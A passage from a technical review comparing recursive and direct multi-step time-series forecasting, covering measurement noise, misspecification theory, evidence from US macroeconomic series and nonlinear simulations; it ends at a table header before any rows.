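When measurement noise makes up 2% of the variance, the recursive strategy loses its advantage at around 80 observations. At λ = 0.9, recursion has higher variance as well as larger bias. The one-step slope estimated from a noisy record depends on how much the true series happened to vary during the sample, so its variance is 0.60/T, compared with 0.19/T for exact readings. Recursion then multiplies that variance by 4.5. When the noise is very heavy, the break-even length rises again, because there is little left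 for either strategy to predict.

These noise levels are realistic in some fields. *Incorporating measurement error in n = 1 psychological autoregressive modeling* (Schuurman, Houtveen and Hamaker, 2015) found that measurement error made up 30–50% of the variance in the daily mood of eight women, depending on the woman, so λ was between 0.5 and 0.7. Measurement error there includes any influence that fades before the next reading, so a diary filled in once a day contains more of it than one filled in every hour. More frequent readings can therefore help here, although they could not when the readings were exact.

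### Adding lags

A forecaster who keeps the recursive strategy can give its model more lags, which averages out some of the measurement error in each reading. With φ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, the best one-step forecast from the whole past puts weights of 0.27, 0.17 and 0.11 on the last three readings, most recent first, and each further weight is 0.63 times the one before. The next table gives the 4-step MSE on a very long series when both strategies use the same lags.

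| Lags | Recursive | Direct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.975 | 0.892 | 9.2% |
| 2 | 0.899 | 0.865 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 0.867 | 0.856 | 1.3% |
| 4 | 0.858 | 0.852 | 0.7% |
| All | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |

The last row is an example of a general result. In *When are Direct Multi-step and Iterative Forecasts Identical?*, McElroy (2015) proved that for a wide class of linear models, direct and recursive forecasts are identical if they use the entire past and the same parameters. He concluded that differences in practice come mainly from the criterion used to fit the parameters.

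The recursive strategy with three lags is more accurate than a direct strategy with one, but each extra lag adds about 0.72/T to the one-step MSE, or 0.014 at T = 50. Going from two lags to three lowers the recursive strategy's 4-step error by 0.032, while going from three to four lowers it by only 0.009. An extra coefficient does not add exactly the same error at step 4 as at step 1. Still, about three lags looks right for 50 observations, although some bias remains.

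US price, wage and money series show the same pattern. Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2004), in *A Comparison of Direct and Iterated Multistep AR Methods*, found that twelve months ahead the direct strategy's MSE was on average 0.87 times the recursive strategy's when both used 4 lags, and 1.00 times when both used 12. They attributed this to a large moving-average component, in which past shocks affect the present value directly as well as through past values. Measurement noise produces such a component, although other things do too.

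Another remedy, which needs fewer parameters, is to model the noise. An AR(1) recorded with error is equivalent to an ARMA(1,1), an autoregression with one lag and one moving-average term. This adds only one parameter to the AR(1) and accounts for every lag. The 4-step forecast is then φ³ times the one-step forecast, and recursion again iterates a correct model. But the model can be hard to estimate. Schuurman and colleagues point out that measurement noise cannot be separated from innovations when φ is zero, and is easier to separate the further φ is from zero. In their simulations, fitting the AR(1) and the noise explicitly recovered the parameters better overall than fitting an ARMA(1,1), and they recommended Bayesian estimation for the sample sizes usual in psychology.

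### The theory of misspecified models

Measurement noise is one of many ways a one-step model can be wrong. *Direct multi-step estimation and forecasting* (Chevillon, 2005) surveys four decades of work on the general problem. The survey starts with Cox, who in 1961 compared exponential smoothing with an AR(1) and argued that if the average of a series can shift, the forecasting model's parameters should depend on the horizon.

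Findley showed in 1983 that, for any stationary series, the best slope for a one-lag forecast at step h is the lag-h autocorrelation, ρ(h). To reach it by iteration, the one-step slope must be the hth root of ρ(h). At step 4 in the worked example, that root is 0.757, while one-step least squares gives 0.45. Using 0.757 would give the best possible one-lag forecast at step 4 but raise the one-step MSE from 0.80 to 0.89. If h is even and ρ(h) is negative, no real root exists, and the best slope for iteration is zero. Findley also chose lags separately for each step on two textbook series. This reduced MSE by about 4% on one series, and by 2.6% at step 5 and 10.6% at step 10 on the other.

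Bhansali gave the size of the two-step penalty for a one-lag model on a long series:

recursive MSE ÷ direct MSE = 1 + [ρ(2) − ρ(1)²]² / [1 − ρ(2)²].

The noisy AR(1) has ρ(1) = 0.45 and ρ(2) = 0.405, which give the 4.9% penalty found above. For a first-order moving average, in which only neighbouring values are correlated, the penalty is at most 6.25%. For the earlier example in which each value is −0.5 times the value two steps before, it is 33%.

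Weiss (1991) proved that, in large samples, fitting a model to its multi-step errors gives the lowest multi-step MSE the model can achieve, whether or not the model is correct. In his simulations with 100 observations and several kinds of misspecification, multi-step fitting helped only when the series was close to a random walk or when the model left out a lagged outside predictor.

Tiao and Xu (1993) studied a case close to this one, exponential smoothing, which forecasts a weighted average of past values with weights that shrink by a factor θ per step. This is the correct model for a random walk recorded with error. On a series that returns to its average, such as a noisy AR(1), smoothing is wrong at long horizons because it extends the latest level indefinitely. Tiao and Xu showed that choosing θ by one-step errors then becomes less accurate, relative to choosing it by errors at the forecast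 horizon, as the horizon grows. The ratio of the two MSEs can approach 2. On a textbook series, with between 101 and 157 observations for fitting, the one-step fit was more accurate up to about step 7. After that, its MSE was 1.3 to 1.6 times that of the horizon-specific fit. From step 15 onwards the horizon-specific θ was 1, so the better forecast was the sample average. When smoothing is the right model, fitting it to h-step errors multiplies the variance of the estimated θ by 1 + (h − 1)(1 − θ²), which is about 8 for θ = 0.6 and h = 12.

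Clements and Hendry reached a related result by simulation in 1996. The direct strategy gained accuracy when the forecaster estimated a unit root (the random-walk case, φ = 1) instead of imposing it, and the model left out a negative moving-average term. Both conditions seemed necessary. A random walk recorded with error and fitted with one lag meets both.

These results assume that the model's misspecification stays fixed as the series grows, in which case the direct strategy must eventually win. Schorfheide (2005) considered misspecification that shrinks as the series length T grows. In a compact version from Gonzalez Casasus (2026), the true process is an autoregression plus a moving-average part multiplied by α/√T. Squared bias and estimation variance then both fall at the rate 1/T, so neither dominates however long the series is. This describes the top of the first table, where the share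 of noise that recursion can tolerate shrinks as the series lengthens. The practical conclusion is to estimate the trade-off between bias and variance for the series at hand. *Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs* (2025) derives criteria that choose the lag length, shrinkage and type of estimator together, from estimates of the forecast error at the horizon of interest.

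Somalwar and colleagues, who ranked the recursive strategy first for exact observations, proved that the ranking of long-run error reverses when the forecaster sees a linear system only partly or with sensor noise and uses just the latest observation. The direct strategy then has the lowest error, a one-step model trained on multi-step errors comes second, and ordinary recursion comes last. The direct forecast is the best of all linear forecasts, while the forecast from the multi-step-trained model is the best of those that iterating a one-step model can produce. Ordinary recursion uses one forecast from that restricted set, chosen by its one-step fit. Each method can therefore at best match the one ranked above it.

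Recursion can also err in the opposite direction from the worked example. In one of their systems, two linked variables both fade by a factor of 0.9 per step, and the forecaster records only the first, with noise. The one-step slope converges to 0.99, so the iterated forecast fades far too slowly. They also saw the reversed ranking in a nonlinear system, with 300 observations and horizons from 5 to 25. That result is closer to the short-series case than their theorem, which compares only the errors that remain with unlimited data.

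### Green and colleagues on where recursive variance comes from

The main contribution of Green and colleagues concerns estimation variance. Iterating a one-step model turns its coefficients into a new set of h-step coefficients. The Jacobian of this map, the matrix of its derivatives, determines how an error in the one-step coefficients carries over. Their result is

recursive variance at step h ≈ T_h × one-step variance,

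where T_h depends on the Jacobian and on the second moments of the inputs. With one lag and slope b, it reduces to h²b^(2h−2), the factor in the calculations above. At h = 4 it is 8.5 for b = 0.9 and 0.13 for b = 0.45, and it exceeds 1 when b is above 0.63.

The factor T_h compares recursion with its own one-step fit, so a large T_h does not mean that recursion has more variance than the direct strategy. With exact readings, φ = 0.9 and h = 4, the variance of the recursive slope is 8.5 × 0.19/T = 1.62/T, compared with 1.98/T for the direct slope.

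To check the formula, Green and colleagues simulated two-lag autoregressions recorded with error, over the whole range of stable coefficients and with noise levels up to 1. They fitted two-lag models to 10,000 training observations, 50 times for each setting. Predicted and measured variance agreed almost perfectly when measurement noise was near zero, but less well as the noise grew. They attribute the weaker agreement to the bias that noisy inputs cause in the coefficients. Another likely cause is that measurement noise makes the regression errors correlated over time, which the usual variance formula does not account for. In the worked example, that formula gives a variance of 0.80/T for the one-step slope, and Bartlett's formula gives 2.07/T.

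In the same simulations, they found that innovation noise favours recursion and measurement noise favours the direct strategy. With 10,000 observations and two coefficients, estimation variance is about 0.02% of the noise variance, so bias explains almost all of this result. The result agrees with the theory above but doesn't show when a short series has enough data for the direct strategy.

Their explanation of the finding is weaker. They note that their error floor, which applies the true coefficients to the noisy record, can be lower at step 2 than at step 1. But smaller coefficients can give an error below that floor. For φ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, the one-step floor is 1.00, no better than forecasting the average, while an ordinary one-lag regression has an error of 0.80. In any case, the irreducible noise at step 2 is the same for both strategies.

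### Is the bias of linear strategies equal?

Green and colleagues' claim that linear strategies have no bias gap fails with one lag whenever the two-step autocorrelation is negative. With two lags, their proof is essentially sound. A one-step model with coefficients b₁ and b₂ gives two-step coefficients b₁² + b₂ and b₁b₂. Matching these to any target pair α₁ and α₂ means solving b₁³ − α₁b₁ + α₂ = 0, and a cubic always has a real root.

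In the worked example, with two lags, φ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, the best two-step coefficients are 0.302 and 0.229. Only one one-step model reproduces them when iterated, and its coefficients are −0.77 and −0.30. It forecasts a low value after two high ones, although high values tend to follow high values in this series. Its one-step MSE is 2.83, nearly three times that of forecasting the average. One-step least squares instead gives 0.336 and 0.254, which become 0.367 and 0.085 when iterated. The two-step MSE is then 0.811, against 0.794 for the direct strategy, and more data will not remove this 2.1% gap.

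Their claim that recursion can have the lower bias holds up better for nonlinear models. Their example is a one-step forecast with a product term,

ŷ(t+1) = b₁y(t) + b₂y(t−1) + b₃y(t)y(t−1).

Substituting it into itself gives five terms at step 2:

| Term | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| y(t) | b₁² + b₂ |
| y(t−1) | b₁b₂ |
| y(t)y(t−1) | b₃(b₁ + b₂) |
| y(t)² | b₁b₃ |
| y(t)²y(t−1) | b₃² |

The paper prints b₁ + b₂² and 2b₁b₂ for the first two coefficients. These cannot be right, because with b₃ = 0 they should reduce to the coefficients of the linear model, but the error does not affect the argument. A direct two-step model of the same form has only the first three terms, so if the one-step model is correct and the readings are exact, the direct model is biased and the recursive one is not. The recursive model feeds back an average instead of an actual value, but this causes no bias here because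 the formula is linear in the latest value. If the formula squared the latest value, the recursive forecast would be biased.

In their experiment on the ETTm1 transformer readings, both networks had 50 lags and a single hidden layer of two units. The recursive network has about 105 parameters. The "direct" one has about 108 and returns both steps at once, so it is really a multi-output network. For each training size, they trained both networks with 50 random seeds on up to 60% of the series and tested them on the last 40%. The recursive network may have had lower error because it passes its input through the hidden layer twice to reach step 2. This lets it represent more complicated functions with the same weights, which could help a lot when there are only two hidden units. Its larger variation between seeds reflects both the random starting weights and the data, so it measures estimation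 variance only loosely.

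## 170 US macroeconomic series

Using the AR(1) formulas requires knowing the process behind the series. Nobody knows the process behind industrial production or clothing prices, so forecasters of real series can only compare the errors of actual forecasts. In 2006, Marcellino and colleagues published such a comparison for 170 monthly US series. The largest earlier comparison they knew of covered nine series and had mixed results.

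### How the comparison worked

Most of the series run from January 1959 to December 2002. They cover income, output and sales (38 series), employment (27), construction, inventories and orders (37), interest rates and asset prices (33), and prices, wages and money (35). Many of them trend or drift, so Marcellino and colleagues modelled their monthly changes and converted the forecasts back to levels 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. Their recursive models forecast each monthly change in turn and add up the results, while their direct models forecast the total change over the horizon with one regression.

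The first forecasts date from January 1979 and use about 20 years of data. Each month, the researchers added one observation, re-estimated every model and forecast again. The fitting samples therefore grew from about 240 observations to about 500, although series that started late could have as few as 120.

They chose the number of lags in four ways: always 4, always 12, or between 0 and 12 according to the AIC or the BIC. For a regression with n rows, k coefficients and a sum of squared residuals SSR, the two criteria are

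AIC = ln(SSR/n) + 2k/n

BIC = ln(SSR/n) + k·ln(n)/n,

and the forecaster picks the number of lags with the lowest value. With 240 rows, an extra lag must reduce the residual variance by about 0.8% to satisfy the AIC and about 2.3% to satisfy the BIC, so the BIC picks shorter models. For the recursive strategy the residuals come from the one-step model, and for the direct strategy from the h-step regression.

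A direct-to-recursive MSE ratio below 1 might be due to chance, so Marcellino and colleagues estimated what ratios to expect if the recursive model were right. They fitted an autoregression to each series and modelled the correlations between the 170 sets of residuals with four common factors, estimated separately before and after the start of 1983, when many US series became less volatile. They used these models to simulate 200 artificial data sets and repeated the whole forecasting exercise on each. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets with a lower ratio than the real one. The direct strategy is less efficient when the recursive model is right, so the artificial ratios tend to be above 1, and even a real ratio of 1 can be evidence against the recursive model.

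### Results by horizon and number of lags

The table gives the mean ratio of the direct strategy's MSE to the recursive strategy's over the 170 series. Brackets show the 10th to 90th percentile range.

| Lags | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.99 (0.97–1.02) | 0.99 (0.92–1.04) | 1.00 (0.90–1.08) | 1.05 (0.85–1.23) |
| 12 | 1.01 (0.98–1.02) | 1.01 (0.97–1.05) | 1.03 (0.95–1.11) | 1.10 (0.93–1.29) |
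| BIC | 0.98 (0.92–1.03) | 0.97 (0.86–1.05) | 0.99 (0.86–1.10) | 1.05 (0.88–1.20) |
| AIC | 1.00 (0.97–1.04) | 1.01 (0.95–1.06) | 1.02 (0.94–1.11) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |

The mean difference in MSE between the direct and recursive strategies is 3% or less up to a year ahead. At 24 months, the recursive strategy is more accurate on average with every lag choice, by 5% to 10%. The differences also vary more across series at longer horizons. With 4 lags at 24 months, the direct MSE is at least 15% lower than the recursive MSE for a tenth of the series and at least 23% higher for another tenth.

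The test gives opposite results for the short and long models. With 4 lags, the mean ratio of 1.00 at 12 months has a p-value below 0.005, so the 4-lag model is wrong for at least some series, even though its bias and the direct strategy's extra variance cancel on average. With 12 lags, the mean ratios are higher than in nearly all the artificial data sets, so the direct strategy did worse than it would have if the 12-lag model were exactly right. Estimation variance in a stable process cannot explain this, but the autoregressive coefficients of the real series may have changed over the 44 years, while those of the artificial series stayed constant.

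The direct strategy's disadvantage also grows with the number of coefficients. Marcellino and colleagues repeated the exercise on 2,000 pairs of series, forecasting each series from its own lags and the other's. With 4 lags, adding the second series raises the number of coefficients in each direct regression from 5 to 9 and the mean 24-month ratio from 1.05 to 1.09. With 12 lags, it raises the number of coefficients from 13 to 25 and the ratio from 1.10 to 1.16.

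Among the eight combinations of strategy and lag choice, a recursive model had the lowest MSE for 70% of the series at 3 months and 81% at 24 months. The recursive model with AIC lags had the lowest mean MSE at every horizon, sometimes tied with others. The percentages overstate the evidence because the series share the same recessions and the 24-month forecasts cover only 11 non-overlapping periods.

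### Prices, wages and money

Results for the 35 series on prices, wages and money differ from the overall averages, with the direct strategy beating short recursive models by a wide margin.

| Series | Lags | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, wages, money | 4 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| | 12 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| | BIC | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
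| | AIC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| All others | 4 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| | 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.11 |
| | BIC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| | AIC | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.11 |

(Mean ratio of direct to recursive MSE.)

These ratios compare the two strategies with the same lag choice, so they do not show which of the eight forecasts is best. The next table compares all eight with the 4-lag recursive model at the 12-month horizon.

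| Series and strategy | 4 lags | 12 lags | BIC | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, wages, money: recursive | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Prices, wages, money: direct | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| All others: recursive | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| All others: direct | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

For prices, switching a 4-lag model from recursive to direct forecasting cuts the MSE by 13%, but using 12 lags with the recursive strategy cuts it by 20%. With 12 lags, switching to direct forecasting brings almost no further improvement.

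As with measurement noise, the one-step model had too few lags. Marcellino and colleagues took the eight wage and price series on which the direct strategy gained most and fitted models with a moving-average term, whose coefficient θ was between 0.50 and 0.94. For clothing prices, the month-to-month change in inflation is almost purely a first-order moving average with θ = 0.93. A random walk measured with error has exactly this form, and this value of θ means that the error variance is about 190 times the variance of the shocks to underlying inflation. The best forecast under this model is exponential smoothing with θ = 0.93, which puts only 25% of its weight on the latest 4 months of inflation and 58% on the latest 12.

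Many past values help to forecast such series, so an autoregression needs many coefficients to capture them. Whether the extra coefficients improve the forecasts depends on the series. On prices, wages and money, going from 4 to 12 lags lowers the recursive strategy's MSE by 12% to 21%, depending on the horizon. On the other series it raises the MSE by 1% to 5%. Forecasters who don't know which kind of series they have therefore risk more by using too few lags than by using too many, at least with 240 or more observations.

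The AIC handled both kinds of series fairly well, but the BIC usually selected too few lags for the price series. In a process like the one for clothing prices, each extra lag improves the one-step fit only slightly, but together the extra lags matter a lot for forecasts a year ahead. The direct strategy is less affected because it selects lags by their fit at the forecast horizon.

At 12 months, the direct forecast with AIC lags was slightly better than the recursive forecast on the price series, at 0.80 against 0.83, but worse on the other 135 series, at 1.05 against 1.01. Theory had suggested a better result for the direct strategy, because if the true process has infinitely many lags, direct forecasts with AIC lags are more accurate on very long series than any recursive autoregression.

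### Ten years of data or twenty

Marcellino and colleagues let the fitting sample grow, so their averages mix different series lengths. Pesaran and colleagues used the same 170 series but fitted every model to a moving window of either 120 or 240 months. Their results are the most direct evidence from real data on the effect of series length. The table shows the direct strategy's average relative MSE divided by the recursive strategy's.

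| Lag choice and window | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC, 120 months | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.22 |
| AIC, 240 months | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.11 |
| BIC, 120 months | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| BIC, 240 months | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

With AIC lags, doubling the window halved the direct strategy's disadvantage at 12 and 24 months, as expected if estimation variance is proportional to 1/T. With BIC lags and a 240-month window, the direct strategy was more accurate at every horizon. But the models selected by BIC had only about two predictors on average, and their recursive forecasts were poor. The recursive strategy with AIC lags was more accurate than the direct strategy with BIC lags at all four horizons.

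The ordinary AIC and BIC also assume independent errors, while the errors of an h-step regression overlap. Pesaran and colleagues adjusted the penalties for the overlap and reported that one version generally helped the direct forecasts with AIC lags, though the improvement was small and uneven. With 120 months of data, it lowered the average relative MSE from 1.015 to 1.012 at 3 months but raised it from 1.08 to 1.10 at 12 months.

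The study also tested models that forecast each series with the help of five factors, one from each group of series. Each factor is a weighted average that captures as much of its group's common movement as possible. For the four groups other than prices, wages and money, the recursive factor model with AIC lags beat the single-series model at every horizon and with both windows. Among the factor models, the recursive ones were better on average with 120 months of data, while the direct ones were better at most horizons with 240. One likely reason for the direct models' advantage is that a recursive factor model must also forecast the factors, which adds a second model that can be wrong.

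For individual series, the evidence is weak. Pesaran and colleagues compared each method with the single-series recursive forecast whose lag length was chosen by AIC. In most of these comparisons, a formal test found a difference in accuracy for only 15% to 20% of the series.

### Forecasts after 2002

Central banks often need conditional forecasts, such as inflation given an assumed path for interest rates, and banks' stress tests use them too. The usual method iterates a VAR and adjusts its forecast for the gap between the assumed path and the path the VAR predicts. McCracken and McGillicuddy (2017), in *An Empirical Investigation of Direct and Iterated Multistep Conditional Forecasts*, compared this method with a direct regression that includes the assumed path among its inputs.

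Their example with one-step forecasts shows how the VAR can fail. Suppose that interest rates follow an AR(1) with coefficient 0.8 and that past interest rates do not affect inflation, but that shocks to interest rates and inflation have a correlation of −0.5 in the fitting data. If the correlation changes to +0.5 in the month of the forecast, the VAR's MSE is 1.75 and the direct regression's is 1.27, in units of the inflation shock's variance. Ignoring the interest rate would give an MSE of 1. The VAR does worse than the direct regression because it relies more heavily on the correlation.

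McCracken and McGillicuddy used 121 series from FRED-MD, a public database of monthly US data, and drew 2,000 pairs from them, as Marcellino and colleagues had done. They first repeated the earlier comparison of ordinary, unconditional forecasts and got nearly the same results. They then forecast the years 2003 to 2016, using data starting in either 1959 or 1984, when the long economic calm known as the Great Moderation began. The table gives mean direct-to-recursive MSE ratios for unconditional forecasts.

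| Series and lags | Horizon | Forecasts 1979–2002, data from 1959 | Forecasts 2003–2016, data from 1959 | Forecasts 2003–2016, data from 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs without prices, wages or money, 4 lags | 12 months | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| | 24 months | 1.12 | 1.05 | 0.93 |
| Pairs without prices, wages or money, 12 lags | 12 months | 1.07 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| | 24 months | 1.18 | 1.06 | 0.92 |
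| Prices, wages and money, 4 lags | 12 months | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| | 24 months | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Prices, wages and money, 12 lags | 12 months | 1.03 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| | 24 months | 1.02 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

The last column is evidence against the view that short series favour recursion. Starting in 1984 leaves 228 months before the first forecast, less than half as many as starting in 1959, yet the direct strategy does better. For prices, using 12 lags also no longer closes the gap. The conditional forecasts changed in the same direction, but by less. For pairs without price series, the 24-month ratio with 4 lags fell from 1.12 to 1.04. The direct strategy may have gained less here because a 24-month conditional regression has 24 extra coefficients, one for each month of the assumed path.

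McCracken and McGillicuddy considered two possible causes. One was that the VARs had become more misspecified, but their forecast errors failed fewer tests in the later sample. This is not conclusive, because the tests are also less likely to detect misspecification over a shorter forecast period. The other was that simple direct regressions work better when there is less to predict. Between 1959–1983 and 1984–2008, the direct model's fit to the data improved more, or worsened less, than the VAR's in 86% of cases for output and employment series and in about 70% for prices at 24 months. But the direct strategy gained most in forecasting prices, so changes in fit do not explain the pattern well.

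The reversal rests on 14 years of forecasts, which include the 2008 financial crisis and only seven separate two-year periods. In a simple test at 24 months, using data from 1984 and 4 lags, the direct strategy was significantly better in 6% of comparisons for pairs without price series, and the recursive strategy in 4%. The result for prices is much firmer. With 4 lags, the direct strategy was significantly better in 37% of comparisons and the recursive strategy in 1%.

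Recent work on macroeconomic data has not settled which strategy is more accurate. *Ensembled Direct Multi-Step forecasting methodology with comparison on macroeconomic and financial data* (2025) favours the direct strategy, partly because small errors in early recursive forecasts can accumulate, although they also fade in a stationary series. *Bayesian Dynamic Factor Models for High-Dimensional Matrix-Valued Time Series* (2024), which covers the G7 economies, includes an example that favours recursion. After the 2008–09 recession, a direct factor model forecast US growth of about 5% in early 2010, well ahead of the actual recovery, while the recursive forecasts followed the slow recovery more closely. This is only one episode, and the two models also differed in ways other than strategy.

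*Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) cites the 2006 result as a reason to iterate its econometric models of financial volatility, provided that they are not badly misspecified. That condition matters because volatility measures are noisy and shocks to them fade slowly, much like the price series on which recursive models with few lags were less accurate than direct ones.

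### Local projections against vector autoregressions

Separating bias from variance requires simulations, which can be modelled on real data. *Local Projections vs. VARs*, by Li, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf, uses such simulations to separate the two for impulse response estimates. Local projections correspond to the direct strategy and VARs to the recursive one.

They start with a case that they can solve by formula:

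y(t) = ρ·y(t−1) + ε₁(t) + ε₂(t) + (α/√T)·ε₂(t−1).

The researcher observes y and the shock ε₁, and wants to estimate the effect of ε₁ after h steps, which is ρ^h. Both methods use one lag, so they omit the last term. The local projection is still unbiased in large samples, because ε₁ is unrelated to anything the projection leaves out. The VAR is biased from step 2 onwards.

With ρ = 0.9, α = 5, T = 200 and both shock variances equal to 1, the omitted coefficient is 0.35. At step 12, with everything multiplied by T, the VAR has a squared bias of 3.28 and a variance of 2.78, for an MSE of 6.06. The local projection's MSE is 9.77, all of it variance. The VAR has the lower MSE even though bias makes up more than half of its error. The local projection becomes more accurate only when the omitted coefficient exceeds about 0.52, or about 0.26 if T is 800.

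To find out how large such omissions are in practice, Li and colleagues used a model with six common factors, fitted to 207 quarterly US series from 1959 to 2014. They drew 6,000 sets of five variables from it, half with the federal funds rate and half with federal government spending. For each set, they simulated 5,000 samples of 200 quarters from the process the model implies, then estimated impulse responses up to 20 quarters ahead with 4 lags. None of the processes is exactly a 4-lag VAR, and in the median one, 23% of the total size of the true VAR coefficients lies beyond the fourth lag.

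The local projection and the VAR performed about equally up to 4 quarters ahead, which was also the number of lags. After that, the local projection's bias stayed near zero, but its variance stayed high. The VAR's variance fell quickly towards zero, and its bias was largest at horizons moderately beyond 4 quarters. A researcher would usually have to give squared bias at least four times as much weight as variance to prefer the local projection at these horizons. MSE weights them equally, so by that measure the VAR was better for most processes at almost every horizon.

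Methods that shrink the estimates did better still. Local projections with a penalty for responses that are not smooth across horizons were usually best up to 4 quarters ahead. After that, a VAR with its coefficients pulled towards zero was usually best, unless bias mattered much more than variance. With 100 quarters instead of 200, variance rose more than bias, which made shrinkage more attractive. Using 8 lags moved the point where the methods diverge from step 4 to step 8. With more persistent processes, the VAR still did better at long horizons, but the results of shrinking it depended more on the choice of target.

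These gaps are much larger than in forecasting, because the error of an impulse response does not include future shocks. The simulated economies also have constant coefficients, so they cannot reproduce whatever changed in the data that McCracken and McGillicuddy studied. Even in these stable economies, the data gave little help in choosing a method. The AIC almost always picked very few lags, and for the vast majority of processes the usual criteria failed to detect even substantial misspecification of the 4-lag VAR.

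## Simulated nonlinear series of 50, 100 and 400 observations

Ben Taieb and Atiya also used simulations to separate bias from variance, but two of their three processes were nonlinear, and their series had 50, 100 or 400 observations. They added no measurement error, so all the noise is innovation noise.

### Three processes and two kinds of model

The first process, a smooth transition autoregression (STAR), moves gradually between two linear formulas:

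y(t) = (1 − G)·A + G·B + ε(t),

where A = 0.3·y(t−1) + 0.6·y(t−2), B = 0.1 − 0.6·y(t−1) + 1.4·y(t−2), and the weight G is 1/(1 + e^(−10·y(t−1))).

G is near 0 when the latest value is well below zero, so the next value roughly follows A, and near 1 when it is well above, so the next value roughly follows B. Formula B alone would make the series swing more and more widely, but the swings eventually take the series below zero, where A reduces them. The shocks have a standard deviation of 0.01.

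The other two processes imitate the annual count of sunspots. The nonlinear one (NLAR) is a neural network with a linear part and two hidden units, which other researchers had fitted to that series. One hidden unit is so steep that it works as a switch, adding 2.44 to the next value when a combination of past values crosses zero. The linear one (LAR) is a six-lag autoregression with a coefficient of 1.32 on the latest value. Both have shocks of variance 1.

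Ben Taieb and Atiya forecast each process with nearest neighbours and with small neural networks of up to five hidden units. They chose the number of lags, neighbours (K) and hidden units, and the penalty on large weights, by five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model on four fifths of the data and tests it on the rest.

For each process and length, they generated 2,000 training series, fitted every strategy to each one, and forecast from the same 2,000 test inputs. To find the true expected values needed to measure bias, they continued the process 30,000 times from each test input.

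The published results are curves, not numbers, but the plot scales show the orders of magnitude. The table gives the highest value marked on each axis, a rough guide to the worst strategy's error at its worst step.

| Process and model | Component | T = 50 | T = 100 | T = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLAR, nearest neighbours | Squared bias | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| | Variance | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| NLAR, neural network | Squared bias | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.015 |
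| | Variance | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| LAR, nearest neighbours | Squared bias | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| | Variance | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| LAR, neural network | Squared bias | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| | Variance | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

As the series gets longer, the neural networks' variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/T and their bias falls faster, but the nearest-neighbour bias hardly falls. Averaging similar past stretches pulls forecasts of peaks and troughs towards the middle, and the best number of neighbours rises with the length of the series, so some of this bias remains. With 400 observations, bias is therefore the larger problem for nearest neighbours and variance for neural networks.

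### How each strategy's standing changes with length

The comparison included several variants of the three main strategies. One iterates a one-step model but refits its parameters for each step h to minimise the errors of the iterated h-step forecast. Another iterates a single model trained on the errors at all steps. A third fits a separate multi-output model for each step, trained on that step and the steps immediately before and after it. The first two were tested only with nearest neighbours.

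| Strategy | On short series | As T grows to 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive | At its best relative to the others, though generally with the highest variance | Loses ground in bias and variance, except on LAR |
| Direct | Held back by variance | Gains steadily, and generally has the lowest bias at T = 400 |
| Recursive, refitted for each step | Close to direct or better | Falls behind direct |
| Multi-output | Very low variance, but high bias at early steps | Variance advantage shrinks a little |
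| Recursive, trained on all steps | Variance similar to multi-output, generally more bias | Same pattern as multi-output |
| Three-step window | Low variance without the large early bias | Remains among the better strategies |

Whether the recursive or the direct strategy is more accurate can depend on the kind of model. With nearest neighbours, the recursive strategy generally had the highest variance and became less accurate relative to the others as the series grew. With neural networks, it had an advantage on NLAR and LAR, where the direct strategy had high variance. A network with two hidden units has the same form as NLAR, and one with no hidden units is a linear autoregression like LAR, so the recursive strategy iterated a model that could match the true process. Neither kind of model has the form of the STAR process, and the recursive strategy had no similar advantage on it.

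### What a fed-back forecast leaves out

As in the earlier example of a squared value, even a perfect one-step model gives biased recursive forecasts if it is nonlinear. Suppose that y(t+1) = f(y(t)) + ε(t+1), where the shocks have variance σ², and let m = f(y(t)) be the one-step forecast. The value after that is f(m + ε(t+1)) + ε(t+2). For small shocks,

f(m + ε) ≈ f(m) + ε·f′(m) + ½ε²·f″(m).

The shock averages zero and its square averages σ², so the expected value at step 2 is about f(m) + ½σ²f″(m). The recursive strategy feeds m back in and forecasts f(m), which leaves out ½σ²f″(m). The missing term is zero if f is linear. Otherwise it grows with the innovation variance, and more data does not remove it because it does not depend on T. Ben Taieb and Hyndman (2014) conclude in *Boosting multi-step autoregressive forecasts* that if the forecaster knew the process exactly, the recursive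 and direct strategies would be equivalent for a linear f, but only the direct strategy would be optimal for a nonlinear one.

This changes the earlier finding that the size of the shocks does not matter in a correctly specified AR(1). For a nonlinear process it does, as an example shows. Let

y(t+1) = 2·sin(y(t)) + ε(t+1),

with the angle in radians and normal shocks. If the latest value is 1.57, its sine is 1 and the one-step forecast is 2. Feeding 2 back in gives a step-2 forecast of 2·sin(2) = 1.82. The true expected value is lower, because the curve bends downwards around 2. For normal shocks it is exactly 1.82 × e^(−σ²/2).

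| Standard deviation of shocks | True expected value | Recursive forecast | Bias | Bias by the formula | Squared bias ÷ irreducible noise |
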